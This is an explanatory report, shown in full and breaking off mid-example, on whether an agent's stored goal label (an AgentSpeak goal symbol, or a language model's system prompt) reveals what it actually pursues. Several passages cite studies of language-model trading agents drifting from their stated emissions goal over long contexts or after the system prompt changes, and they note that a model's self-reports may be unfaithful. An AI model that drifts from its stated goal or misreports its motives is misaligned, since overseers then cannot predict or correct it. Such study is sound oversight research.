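# Goal labels and operative goals in agents that store their goals explicitly

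## What it means for an agent to store its goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes an environment and acts in it, usually in pursuit of some goal. Many agents keep a written record of that goal, such as a symbol in a program or an English sentence, which anyone with access to the system can look up. The people who supervise these agents would like to learn from the record what the agent will pursue. How reliably they can do so depends on how the rest of the agent uses the record.

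Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, describe a robot whose program represents the goal of being at some location as `l(X,Y)`. Suppose the robot carries parcels around a building, and its memory currently holds the goal `l(3,4)`. An overseer (a person or system that inspects an agent to predict or correct what it does) who reads only this entry learns little. Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool explain that `l` means "at location", but the overseer can't learn this from the entry. The overseer also can't tell whether the program contains any routine for reaching that place, what the robot will do if a door on the way is locked, or whether it will check that it has arrived.

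The other case is an agent built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave such an agent the role of portfolio manager at a fictional financial firm, with a standing instruction to "minimize the carbon emissions caused by the companies in the portfolio". An English speaker can read this instruction without a glossary, but can't tell from it whether the agent will sell the shares it already holds in polluting companies or only avoid buying more. Nor can the reader tell how much profit the agent will give up, or whether the instruction will still affect its behavior after several hundred pages of market news.

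### Beliefs, desires, intentions and plans

The robot's program is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe three things that such a program stores. Its beliefs are its information about the state of the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are the objectives it has to accomplish, which may be numerous and may conflict. Its intentions are the courses of action it has currently chosen. In practice, programmers mostly say "goals" instead of "desires". Definitions of intentions also vary. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define them as the goals that the agent is actively pursuing.

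A BDI agent seldom works out from scratch how to reach a goal. It chooses from a plan library, a stored set of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. The robot's plan for `l(X,Y)` takes one line in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language:

`+!l(X,Y) : bc(B) & B > 0.2 <- go(X,Y).`

The part before the colon is the trigger, which fires when the program acquires the goal `l(X,Y)`. The part between the colon and the arrow is the context condition, which the agent's beliefs must satisfy before the agent may use the plan. Here, the agent must believe that the battery charge is above 0.2. The part after the arrow is the action the robot executes, `go` with the same two coordinates.

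The separate store for intentions comes from philosophy. Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and do not reduce to beliefs plus desires. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel paper by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, Martha Pollack summarises his claim that rational agents concentrate on the intentions they have already adopted and tend to pass over conflicting options without fully weighing them. This appealed to engineers because it offered a way for programs to handle changing conditions. A program that sequences landing aircraft cannot recompute its schedule each time the wind shifts, since the wind may shift again before it finishes, but it also cannot follow an old schedule regardless. It can instead commit to a plan and reconsider it at suitable moments. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture*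 (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) formalised parts of Bratman's theory in logic. Georgeff and others also built working systems, starting in the 1980s with the Procedural Reasoning System, which engineers applied to fault diagnosis on the space shuttle and to managing telecommunications networks.

In the logic, belief, desire and intention are operators that apply to propositions. In working programs, as Rao (1996) remarked, they have tended to be data structures. This matters here because people can inspect a data structure. Rao and Georgeff were explicit that this was a choice, since a system can fit the theory without an identifiable component for each attitude. They even allowed that a program might generate its objectives as it runs and never store them. They gave each attitude its own structure because this helps when the system has to communicate with people, and because they expected it to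 make the system easier to build, maintain and verify. Dennis and colleagues have a similar motive, as they want a report after an accident or a near miss of what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve.

So the goal entry in a BDI agent is there partly for readers, but it is less clear what it amounts to. Georgeff writes in the panel paper that a goal may computationally be no more than the value of a variable, and that what matters is that it "represents some desired end state". Hübner and colleagues observe that in AgentSpeak, as programmers use it, goals are "only implicit in the plans". If that is right, the variable alone represents little, and an overseer who wants to know the end state must look elsewhere in the program.

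### Language models, scaffolds and system prompts

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and produces a continuation. The continuation depends on the model's weights, the many numbers that training has adjusted, mostly on examples of human writing. On its own, the model only outputs text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that stores the objective, a memory and sometimes a written plan, and calls the model repeatedly. The scaffold also connects the model to tools, which are functions the model can invoke by writing a command. In the trading simulation, each step represents one quarter. The scaffold gives the model the new share prices, the model writes commands to buy or sell, and the scaffold executes them and adds the outcome to the text for the next call.

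The system prompt is the standing text that the operator places before everything else the model reads, and it usually contains the objective. Since the model carries over between calls only what the scaffold resends, the system prompt is this design's closest equivalent to the robot's goal entry.

A language model with its goal in a system prompt is only partly like a BDI agent. A BDI interpreter searches for a plan whose trigger matches the goal symbol, and somebody wrote that plan and can read it. A language model has no such plan library. The connection between the sentence about emissions and the sale of an oil company's shares is in the model's weights, and nobody can simply look it up there. The model also processes the system prompt together with the rest of its input, so a stakeholder's email complaining about poor returns reaches it through the same channel as the objective.

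### Labels and what lies behind them

This report distinguishes three things. The *goal slot* is the place in an agent's design where the agent stores its current goal and an overseer can read it. The *goal label* is the symbol or text in the slot, such as `l(3,4)` or the sentence about emissions. The *operative goal content* is what the agent's behaviour is actually organised to bring about across the situations it may face.

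The word "organised" in that last definition excludes side effects. The robot drains its battery on every trip, but when a trip uses little power, it doesn't try to use more. If it finds a corridor blocked and takes another one to the same room, that is evidence that its behaviour is organised around reaching the room. Georgeff gives the example of a traveller who misses a train and can recover because they remember where they wanted to go, whereas conventional software executes each task without any memory of why.

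The clause about situations is needed because a single run fits too many descriptions of what the agent is organised to do. A robot that has driven to (3,4) may be organised to be at (3,4), or to execute the `go` command once and stop wherever that leaves it. On a clear floor with an accurate motor, both kinds of robot would behave the same way. If a wheel slipped, only the first kind would correct for it and keep trying to reach (3,4).

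A claim about an agent's operative goal content is therefore a claim about its actual and possible behaviour, and it implies nothing about what happens inside the agent. Arike and colleagues take much the same position in their experiments. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which one treats a complex system as a rational agent with goals when this yields useful predictions. An agent need not have stable or coherent operative goal content. Its behaviour might serve one end at first and another after a long conversation, or be so inconsistent that a list of its habits predicts it at least as well as any description of an end.

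Organisation researchers long ago drew a similar distinction between official and operative goals. UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2*, a set of course notes, defines an official goal as the outcome an organisation says it is trying to achieve, and an operative goal as the end it seeks through its actual operating procedures. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who explains that official goals reveal little about operative ones because they are deliberately vague and omit the many decisions about means and about which goal takes priority. An agent's goal label can also omit such decisions, even when nobody made it vague on purpose. In one version of the trading task, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. Arike and colleagues added a sentence telling it to sell its high-emission shares at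 that point, to make sure it understood that the goal required this. The comparison with organisations is imperfect because a mission statement may have no effect, whereas a goal label is usually a functioning part of the agent, and experiments can test what it does.

Whether a label is good depends on what the overseer wants from it. The overseer may want to predict the agent's next actions in familiar conditions. For example, if the entry reads `l(3,4)`, the robot will soon set off in that direction. Predicting behaviour in situations nobody has tried, such as a building with a new wing or a market in which the cleanest companies are going bankrupt, is much harder, because past regularities are no longer enough and the label has to capture what the behaviour is organised around. The overseer may also want something it can change in order to change what the agent does.

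A record of an agent's goal can help predict what the agent will do without providing a way to change it, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a status display on a robot might work out the destination from the direction of travel. The display would predict the next few metres very well, but editing it would not change the robot's movement. Another program might store its goals as arbitrary codes. Swapping one code for another might redirect the agent every time, but someone unfamiliar with the codes could not use them to predict where the agent will go.

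### Three tests

We can test the connection between label and behaviour by changing one part of the agent and holding the others fixed. Three such tests recur below. "Passing" refers to one outcome of each test and is not meant as praise.

In the **renaming test**, one changes the goal's name consistently everywhere it occurs and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. The idea goes back to a 1976 critique of AI by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, which *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes at length. McDermott complained that programmers in his field attach "wishful mnemonics", names such as GOAL or UNDERSTAND, to parts of their programs and then mistake the names for evidence of what those parts do. His remedy was to call the thing "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. For the robot, one would replace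 `l` with `G0034` in the goal slot, in the plan's trigger, and in whatever code turns sensor readings into beliefs about location. Changing it in the slot alone would be a different experiment, since the new symbol would then match no plan. Programmers do something like this casually. *Plan Patterns for Declarative Goals in AgentSpeak* (Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, 2006), a poster on the same topic, writes the robot's goal as `loc(X,Y)`, with `loc` in place of `l`.

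An agent passes the test if its behaviour stays the same after the renaming. A pass shows that the ordinary meaning of the word has no effect on what the agent does. The symbol affects behaviour only through its connections to plans, beliefs and actions, so an overseer who understood the label was relying on the programmer to have named things honestly. A failure shows that something in the agent responds to the word itself. This need not be a defect in a language model, because training has tied "emissions" to a great deal of knowledge about power stations and airlines, which lets the model act on the instruction. But it does make the test harder to run, because a fully consistent renaming would have to change the weights, and in practice an experimenter can only rename the word in the text that the model reads.

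In the **slot replacement test**, the experimenter puts a different goal in the slot and leaves everything else alone. The agent passes if its behaviour changes to match the new goal. The experimenter can then redirect the agent by changing the slot, at least over the range of goals tried. A robot that obeys when `l(3,4)` becomes `l(7,1)` may still do nothing when the entry becomes `clean(3,4)`, if its library has no plan for cleaning.

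An agent that fails to pursue the new goal may therefore lack the means to do so, or something outside the slot may be steering it. In a language-model agent, an obvious possible explanation is the record of its earlier actions towards the old goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) set up this situation in the trading simulation. Partway through a run, they rewrote the system prompt to change the goal from maximising profit to minimising emissions, but left the history in place.

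The **plan replacement test** instead keeps the label and changes the plans, or the model, behind it. For the robot, one might change the plan's body to `go(0,0)`. For a language-model agent, one might keep the system prompt and substitute another company's model. The agent's actions will probably change, but it passes if it still pursues the goal that the label describes. For example, a new plan may take the robot to the same room by another staircase. If the agent passes with many different plans, something other than the plans must be keeping it directed at that goal. If it fails, the label did not fix the operative goal content, and an overseer who read the label but not the plans could have been wrong about what the agent was pursuing.

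*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) provides a logic that can express these two replacements formally. It has formulas of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩<sub>ω,ϱ</sub> φ, which mean that the group of agents A can make φ true when certain BDI agents have the plan libraries listed in ω and the initial goals listed in ϱ. Slot replacement changes only ϱ, and plan replacement changes only ω. A formula cannot assign an agent a goal without specifying its plans, because its rational behaviour would then be undefined. An empty plan library is allowed, because it specifies that the agent has no know-how.

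Their running example is a game in which two players compete to bring a piece of gold to a depot. With plans for moving, picking up gold and dropping it, the agent can reach the gold first and win. Without the plans for picking up gold, the agent still has the same goal, but it cannot lift the gold and its rival may win. By contrast, the robot with `go(0,0)` in its plan travels competently to the wrong place whenever its slot contains `l(3,4)`. Both agents fail to do what their labels describe, so an overseer has to see what else the behaviour reliably achieves to tell lost ability from a changed goal.

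All three tests need a way to judge behaviour without relying on the label or the agent's own account of itself. Arike and colleagues chose share trading partly because purchases and sales can be counted, whereas a language model's explanation of its motives may not be faithful. Passing a test is evidence only about the situations in which it was run, so if a robot has never been obstructed, its behaviour has not yet shown whether it is trying to reach its destination.

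## How a goal symbol in a BDI program gets its effect

An interpreter, the program that executes AgentSpeak code, connects the entry `l(3,4)` to the robot's wheels. Rao introduced the language in 1996 as AgentSpeak(L). Later researchers described the interpreter's behaviour in formal rules, so one can follow a goal symbol step by step and see what affects it. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) gives a detailed set of these rules.

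### From the goal to the motors

The interpreter runs in a loop. A new goal passes through it as follows:

1. The interpreter records the goal as an event, `+!l(3,4)`. The plus sign marks an addition and the exclamation mark a goal to achieve. The event joins a set that also contains other news, such as changes in the agent's beliefs.
2. It takes one event out of the set.
3. It searches the plan library for relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event. A trigger matches if filling in its variables makes it identical to the event, so `+!l(X,Y)` matches with X = 3 and Y = 4.
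4. It keeps the applicable plans, meaning those whose context condition follows from the agent's beliefs. If the agent believes `bc(0.8)`, the robot's plan qualifies, because 0.8 is above 0.2.
5. It chooses one applicable plan and adds a copy to the agent's intentions, with the variables filled in. The body of the copy is `go(3,4)`.
6. It picks an intention and executes the next item in its body, here by sending `go(3,4)` to the motors. When a body has no items left, the interpreter deletes that copy of the plan.

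*BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey, gives much the same loop for BDI agents in general. Vieira and colleagues define steps 3 and 4 with two functions:

RelPlans(ps, te) = {(p, θ) | p ∈ ps and {te} ⊨ TrEv(p)θ}

AppPlans(bs, R) = {(p, θ′∘θ) | (p, θ) ∈ R and bs ⊨ Ctxt(p)θθ′}

Here ps is the plan library, te the event, bs the set of beliefs and R the set of relevant plans. TrEv(p) is the trigger of plan p and Ctxt(p) its context condition. The substitutions θ and θ′ replace variables with values, and ⊨ means that the right side follows from the left.

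Neither function refers to the plan's body, so the interpreter finds candidate plans for the goal `l(3,4)` without any information about where those plans would take the robot. The programmer matches plans to goals in advance, because planning from scratch can be too slow for a system with tight deadlines. Vieira and colleagues describe plans in this tradition as invoked "by their effect, rather than simply by name". That is true if the programmer chose triggers that describe what the plans do, but the interpreter only compares symbols.

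A plan's body can also contain goals. Suppose the robot has a delivery plan with the body `!l(3,4); drop(parcel)`. When the interpreter reaches `!l(3,4)`, it posts a new event and suspends the delivery plan. It finds a plan for the new goal in the usual way, stacks that plan on top of the delivery plan, and returns to `drop(parcel)` when the stacked plan finishes.

AgentSpeak has no single place that lists the agent's current goals. `l(3,4)` starts out in the event set. Once the interpreter has selected a plan for it, the symbol remains in the trigger of the copied plan and, if it was a subgoal, in the suspended plan underneath. The outcome of the slot replacement test therefore depends on when one makes the replacement. If someone changes the event to `+!l(7,1)` before the interpreter selects it, the robot drives to (7,1). If they edit the trigger of the copied plan a moment later, the body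 still contains `go(3,4)`, so the robot drives to the old destination even though the trigger contains the new label.

### Which goals get attention

Steps 2, 5 and 6 each involve a choice. The rules leave these choices to three selection functions, which the programmer writes and which do not normally change while the agent runs.

The event selection function picks the one event that the interpreter handles in each cycle. The rules don't guarantee every goal a turn, so a function that always preferred battery warnings could keep `+!l(3,4)` waiting for as long as warnings kept arriving. Hübner and colleagues wrote plans that keep an agent pursuing a goal until it succeeds, but they had to assume that every event has an equal chance of selection. The agent's persistence therefore depends partly on a function that an overseer would not find by looking at the goal or its plans.

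The plan selection function chooses among the applicable plans. If the robot has one plan that uses the lift and another that uses the stairs, this function determines the route. If one of the plans is faulty, the function also determines whether the robot arrives.

The intention selection function decides which intention advances by one step, which matters when an agent has several goals that it cannot sensibly pursue together. Hübner and colleagues program a museum-cleaning robot that may notice several pieces of waste at once and acquire a cleaning goal for each. Alternating between these goals could send it in two directions. A special intention selection function could prevent this, but they instead use plans that let the robot adopt one cleaning goal and store the others as beliefs until their turn comes. Someone who read only the robot's goals would therefore miss the cleaning jobs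 still waiting.

### A low battery, a new name and a wrong plan

Suppose the robot acquires the goal `l(3,4)` when its battery charge is 0.15. The trigger of its only plan still matches, but the context condition fails, so no plan is applicable. Under the basic rules of Vieira and colleagues, the interpreter has already removed the event from the set and now discards it. The robot stays where it is, and no record of the goal remains.

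Working interpreters usually do something more elaborate. Jason, the Java-based interpreter that Hübner and colleagues use, treats the lack of an applicable plan as a failure and posts the event `-!l(3,4)`. The programmer may have written a plan for this event, such as one that posts the original goal again. If not, a setting determines whether Jason reposts the goal or drops the whole intention. One robot might therefore drop the goal while another sets off as soon as somebody charges it, even though the overseer would have read the same `l(3,4)` in both.

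Programmers can also use a failing context condition on purpose. The museum robot's plan for the goal `patrol` requires a charged battery. While the robot recharges, it keeps the goal but doesn't patrol, and it resumes its rounds afterwards. The context condition gives recharging priority over patrolling.

Now suppose that the battery is full and someone renames `l` to `g17` throughout. The plan becomes:

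`+!g17(X,Y) : bc(B) & B > 0.2 <- go(X,Y).`

When the goal `g17(3,4)` arrives, the interpreter matches the symbol in the event to the symbol in the trigger and sends `go(3,4)` to the motors as before. If the selection functions mention `l` by name, it has to be renamed there too. With that done, the label passes the renaming test. Renaming `go` and `bc` as well would require changing the code that connects them to the motors and the battery sensor.

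For the plan replacement test, we restore the old name and change the plan's body to `go(0,0)`. The goal `l(3,4)` arrives, the trigger matches, the battery is sufficient, and the robot drives to (0,0). The motors report success because they executed the command. Since the body is now empty, the interpreter deletes the intention and counts the goal as handled. If `l(3,4)` was a step in the delivery plan, the interpreter goes on to the next step and the robot drops the parcel at (0,0). The rule for starting the next step requires only that an applicable plan for the goal has finished, although Vieira and colleagues explain it informally as requiring the state that the goal represents to come about first, "through the execution of some relevant, applicable plan".

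Hübner and colleagues consider this feature of the language useful. They grant that `l(X,Y)` is clearly meant to describe a state that the robot should reach. But programmers sometimes want to use a plan simply as a procedure, so they think it important that the interpreter does not treat every goal as declarative. A declarative goal, or goal-to-be, describes a state of the world, whereas a procedural goal, or goal-to-do, only triggers plans.

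Some goals in their own programs would be odd to read declaratively. One is `patrol`, which they call deliberately unachievable because the robot never comes to believe a proposition `patrol`. Another, in the plans that queue the cleaning jobs, exists only to set a flag, start the real goal and then remove the flag. An interpreter that required a matching belief before closing a goal would never finish either of them. Programmers who want a declarative goal can add a success test to the end of the plan.

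### Reactions that no goal announces

The actions so far all began with a goal, but a change of belief can also trigger an AgentSpeak plan. Vieira and colleagues describe an agent that learns of a forthcoming concert. If it likes the artist, it acquires the goal of booking tickets and then uses another plan to phone the venue. Before the announcement arrives, none of the agent's goals concerns tickets, so reading them would not reveal that it might make the call.

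Other reactive plans never produce a goal. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020) mention an example from an older BDI system in which the event `thirsty` triggers a plan for making tea. They object that building `thirsty` into the trigger stops the programmer from reusing the recipe when there is another reason to make tea. They also argue that the plan's purpose exists only "in the mind of the designer". Similarly, a robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low does so to keep the charge above some level, but the running program may have no record of that purpose.

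In 2018, Ricci, Bordini, Hübner and Collier proposed AgentSpeak(ER), an extension of the language that addresses this by placing reactions inside the plans for goals. Bordini and colleagues generalise the idea and implement it on two platforms. In their model, every plan in the library has a goal as its trigger, and a reaction to a change of belief can appear only inside such a plan. When a belief changes, the interpreter searches the agent's current intentions for matching reactions. If an intention has an applicable reaction, the interpreter adds that reaction's steps to the intention. If no intention has one, nothing happens. A robot programmed this way would return to its charger only while pursuing a goal whose plan included that reaction.

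They test the model on a negotiation in which one agent announces a task, collects bids from eleven others and awards a contract. In ordinary Jason code, the plans for responding to bids are separate entries in the plan library, and a timer posts the goal `contract` after four seconds. In the new version, a single plan lists the subgoals in order (announce the task, collect the bids, award the contract), and the plan for collecting bids contains the reactions to them. A reader can therefore see from the top-level plan that the agent will go on to award a contract. The new program also ran faster, partly because the interpreter no longer checked the plans for bids while the agent was still sending announcements, though the researchers say the speed gain may be specific to this example.

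This gives every reaction a goal, but it can't ensure that the goal's name is informative. A programmer could put all the reactions in a program under one goal called `run`. The new model also gives each plan a goal condition, a test that ends the plan once it is true. An overseer could learn more from this condition than from the name, but in the negotiation program the condition for collecting bids is just `false`. The plan ends when one of its own steps executes a special "done" action, so an overseer still has to read the plan to learn what counts as having collected the bids.

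### McDermott's warning

Worries about such names are much older than these languages. McDermott's 1976 critique, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, ridiculed three bad habits of AI researchers, all of which he admitted to sharing. One was the use of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a researcher hopes a program does, and he proposed to cure it by renaming. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" (reproduced in *Wishful Mnemonics*, 2023). The researcher is supposed to show that the program understands something, but assumes it by choosing that name. McDermott thought the name would mislead the researcher more than anyone else.

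Renaming `l` to `g17` applies McDermott's check to one symbol, but the word "goal" is also a mnemonic. Morreale, Bonura and colleagues come close to applying the check to that word in *Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents*, where they observe that AgentSpeak(L) treats goals as types of event, and that being committed to an end is then the same as executing a plan. Applying the check to "goal" would mean asking whether a reader of the program would still conclude that `+!l(3,4)` was a goal if the language manual called it a "type 2 event" and never mentioned goals.

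There would be some reason to call the event a goal, because it can set off any of several procedures, depending on what the agent believes about its circumstances. That is at least the kind of flexibility we expect of something that pursues an end. But the robot with the one-line program sends `go(3,4)` even if it is already at (3,4) when the event arrives, and it does not try again if the command leaves it somewhere else. Hübner and colleagues had to write extra plans to correct either behavior. By McDermott's standard, then, the word "goal" is only partly justified for the bare program, and the programmer can justify it further by adding to the program.

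### Whether the plans are the meaning

If the name contributes nothing to what the program does, one might conclude that the meaning of `l` is its plans. Procedural semantics is a similar theory about language. William Woods developed it from the late 1960s for programs that answered questions in English, including one that answered questions about the Apollo moon rocks. That program turned each question into a procedure for searching a database, and Woods took such procedures to be meanings. The meaning of a noun would be a procedure for recognising instances of it, and the meaning of a statement would be a procedure for determining whether it is true. The meaning of an action would be the ability to do it or to tell whether someone has done it.

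The robot has both sorts of procedure for `l`. Its plan gets it to a place, and the code that turns sensor readings into beliefs checks whether it is there. The two normally agree, but in the robot whose plan has the body `go(0,0)`, the plan takes it to (0,0), while the sensor code produces the belief `l(3,4)` only at (3,4). So even if meanings are procedures, plans are only some of those procedures.

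Jerry Fodor attacked procedural semantics in his 1978 article *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother*. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes the article as directed at AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Fodor's main objection was that translating symbols into other symbols does not explain how any of them relate to the world. A compiler translates a program into machine code, which specifies operations on the machine itself, such as moving a number to a register. Fodor suggested that a program simulating the Six-Day War and a program playing chess might compile to the same machine code. If so, nothing in the computation would make its symbols refer to tanks rather than bishops.

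The same objection applies to the robot's program. Its single plan would work equally well, with no change to its text, in a drawing machine where `l` stood for the position of the pen, `bc` for the amount of ink left and `go` for a movement of the arm.

A defender of the theory can reply that the motors and sensors belong to the procedure, so the robot and the drawing machine have different procedures. Fodor's answer was that this turns procedural semantics into a version of verificationism, the doctrine that the meaning of a statement consists in the tests for its truth. If the robot's position sensor develops a fault and reads two metres too far east, the robot's procedure for telling whether it is at (3,4) will give a positive result at the wrong spot. We would like to say that the robot is mistaken about where it is, but if the procedure is the meaning, `l(3,4)` now refers to that spot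 and the robot is right.

Goals raise further difficulties because plans can be bad. If `l(3,4)` means whatever its plans do, then `go(0,0)` is a correct plan for a goal that now means going to (0,0), and the programmer has no bug to fix. An agent also couldn't learn a new way to reach an existing goal. AgentSpeak agents can send each other plans with `tell-how` messages and ask each other to delete plans with `untell-how`. On this theory, a robot that received a plan for using the lift would have acquired a different goal. If its library had no plan for `clean(3,4)` or `paint(3,4)`, the two would have the same meaning because neither would mean anything.

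The robot's plans and selection functions determine its next move whatever `l` means, so the meaning of `l` matters mainly when an overseer wants to know what the robot would do with other plans, or whether something has gone wrong.

One way to improve the theory is to consider the symbol's whole causal role, which includes not only the plans but also the sensors that produce the corresponding belief, the messages that deliver the goal, the selection functions and any success tests. Philosophers call theories of this kind conceptual role semantics. Rey (2018) reports in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* that Fodor rejected them too. A common objection is that if the whole role determines the meaning, any change to it changes the meaning. This seems less serious for a small BDI program than for a human mind, since one can list every line in which `l` occurs. But the list will include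 the line with `go(0,0)`, and the role alone doesn't show that the mistake is in this line rather than in the sensor code.

AI researchers have defended role-based theories against Fodor, for example in *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*, which replies to a later attack by Fodor and Ernest Lepore. The fallacy in the title is explaining a word by repeating it in capitals. An overseer who explains `l` only as LOCATION does something similar. The paper argues that meaning depends on how whole structures of representations relate to each other and to the world.

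Fodor agreed that a computation responds only to the shapes of its symbols. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, quotes his "formality condition", that mental processes have access only to the nonsemantic properties of representations. An interpreter that matches `l` with `l` clearly meets this condition. In his later work, Fodor located meaning in causal or lawlike relations between symbols and the world, as Brook and Stainton (1997) explain in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*. This fits the robot's belief `l(3,4)` well enough, because the sensors usually produce it when the robot is at (3,4). It does not fit the goal directly, since the robot mostly has the goal when it is somewhere else. Perhaps the goal could inherit its content from the belief, as they share a symbol. The goal would then still be about (3,4) when the plan's body is `go(0,0)`, which seems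 right, but `patrol` would have no content, because no sensor ever produces a `patrol` belief.

Two other answers are that the label means what the designer intended, and that it means the state that would count as success. Morreale and colleagues build the second of these into their agents. They define a goal as a pair, g = ⟨σ, π⟩, where σ is the condition under which the goal has succeeded and π the condition under which it is possible. No plan appears in the definition, so their agents can have a goal that they believe to be possible and yet have no way to pursue. The answers differ on the cases above:

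| What the label means | `l(3,4)` with the body `go(0,0)` | `clean(3,4)` with no plan | `patrol` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its plans | Go to (0,0); no mistake | Nothing | Wander about |
| Its causal role | Unclear, as plan and sensors disagree | Whatever the sensors and messages connect with it | Wander about at night if charged |
| The designer's intention | Be at (3,4); the plan is wrong | Have (3,4) clean | Watch over the museum |
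| The success state | Be at (3,4); the plan is wrong | Have (3,4) clean | Daybreak |

The designer's intention gives the most sensible answer in every column, as expected, since these are the answers a designer would give. But the intention has no influence on the robot once the program is written. An overseer may also be unable to find out what it was, perhaps because the designer has left or because the robot received half its plans from other agents. The intention is still a good standard for judging whether a plan is faulty, but it doesn't reliably predict what the robot will do.

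The last entry in the table is strange, but it follows from how Hübner and colleagues program the goal. Their robot drops `patrol`, and counts it as a success, when it perceives that the night is over. The robot does not patrol the museum in order to make the night end. The condition that ends a goal can therefore be quite different from anything the agent's behaviour is organised to achieve.

For `l(3,4)`, the success state is a better guide because it stays the same when the robot receives a new plan and implies that driving to (0,0) is a failure. However, the one-line program does not contain the success state, so an overseer who attributes it to the robot is still guessing what the designer wanted. The robot will accept (0,0) until someone adds a line that checks for the success state.

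## Goals that state their own success condition

Adding a check for the success state would change the robot's goal from procedural (to carry out certain actions) to declarative (to bring about or preserve a state of affairs). *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) sorts the goals of existing agent languages into these two categories and expresses each type of goal as a condition on how events unfold. In the paper's notation, ◇φ means that φ holds at some point, □φ that φ always holds, and Bφ that the agent believes φ.

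| Type of goal | Condition | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement (declarative) | ◇φ | Be at (3,4) |
| Maintenance (declarative) | □φ | Keep the battery above 0.2 |
| Query (declarative) | ◇(Bφ ∨ B¬φ) | Find out whether a door is locked |
| Perform (procedural) | ◇done(a) | Have executed `go(3,4)` |

The robot's one-line program fits the last row.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues hold that a condition of this kind is a goal only if the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing it about. They grant that one could build an agent entirely out of plans that produce the right results, and that its goals would then be "nothing more than a specification of the desired behavior". They favour storing goals explicitly because plans fail in ways their designers didn't foresee, and an agent with a record of what a plan was for can try something else.

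### What plans alone leave out

BDI theory in the early 1990s required an agent to drop a goal once it had achieved the goal or could no longer do so. The programming platforms could not meet this requirement because they treated a goal as an event that triggers plans. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) states that an agent needs a description of its target state in order to check whether it has reached that state, whether the state has become impossible, and whether one goal interferes with another.

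An agent that stores only plans also cannot distinguish a failed plan from a failed goal. If the lift is out of order, the robot's plan to take it has failed, but this is no reason to give up on reaching the room. Without a stored goal, the program has no basis for deciding whether to keep trying.

The researchers wanted to keep the plans because they spare an agent lengthy deliberation and indicate that it has some means to its end. "It is not raining" clearly describes a state, but it is a poor goal for an agent that cannot influence the weather. They therefore looked for a construct that held both a description and a set of plans.

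### The construct Goal(s, P, f)

The construct Goal(s, P, f) has three parts. The success condition s describes the state the agent is trying to reach, and the failure condition f describes when to give up. Both are logical formulas over the agent's beliefs, and they must never both be true. P is a set of guarded plans, C₁ : P₁, …, Cₙ : Pₙ, in which the agent may use plan Pᵢ only if the condition Cᵢ holds. If several conditions hold, the definition doesn't specify which plan to use.

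Execution follows a simple rule:

1. If the agent already believes s or f, it does nothing.
2. Otherwise it runs P while the interpreter watches for both conditions. If the agent comes to believe either one, the interpreter aborts P.
3. If P ends, successfully or not, and the agent believes neither condition, the interpreter starts P again.

The goal succeeds if the run ends with s and fails if it ends with f. Winikoff and colleagues also state the rule as a constraint on the sequence of states S₀, S₁, S₂, … that results from pursuing the goal. The sequence ends at the first state that satisfies s ∨ f, and it is infinite if no state does.

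One example is a hungry cat whose goal is Goal(atfood, findfood, nofood). Here `atfood` stands for ∃X. foodat(X) ∧ location(X), meaning that the cat is at a place where there is food, and `nofood` stands for ¬∃X. foodat(X), meaning that there is no food anywhere. Using the plans under `findfood`, the cat surveys its surroundings, works out a path to the food and follows it.

The cat knows there is food on the table, and it plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. Once it is on the chair, a person moves the chair so that the table is out of range. The plan has failed, but the cat believes neither `atfood` nor `nofood`, so it runs `findfood` again. The new plan leads from the chair to a shelf, along the shelf and down to the table. The cat happens to find food on the shelf. `atfood` is now true, so the cat abandons the rest of its plan and eats there.

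If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would make both jumps and its plan would succeed, but the table would be bare, so it would still have its goal. What it did next would depend on `nofood`. If it had seen the food go to the shelf, `nofood` would be false and it would set off again. If it didn't know where the food was, the outcome would depend on how the program handles missing information. Many logic programs treat a statement as false when they cannot derive it. A cat programmed this way would conclude there was no food and give up, even if the food was in the next room.

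The interpreter also keeps a list of the agent's current goals, which it needs in order to detect conflicts. The cat's entry is Goal(atfood, nofood). An overseer who reads this entry learns what will count as success and what will make the cat give up, neither of which the bare symbol `l(3,4)` showed. The entry leaves out the plans, so the overseer still can't tell how the cat will pursue the goal.

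### A closing test for the misdirected robot

AgentSpeak has no such construct, but Hübner and colleagues show that a programmer can get much the same effect with ordinary plans. The basic pattern adds a test to the end of each plan:

`+!g : c <- p; ?g.`

Here `g` is the goal, `c` the context condition and `p` the rest of the plan. The test `?g` checks whether the agent believes `g`. If the agent doesn't, the test fails, so the plan fails.

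We can now return to the robot whose plan for `l(X,Y)` contains `go(0,0)`. With the closing test, its program reads:

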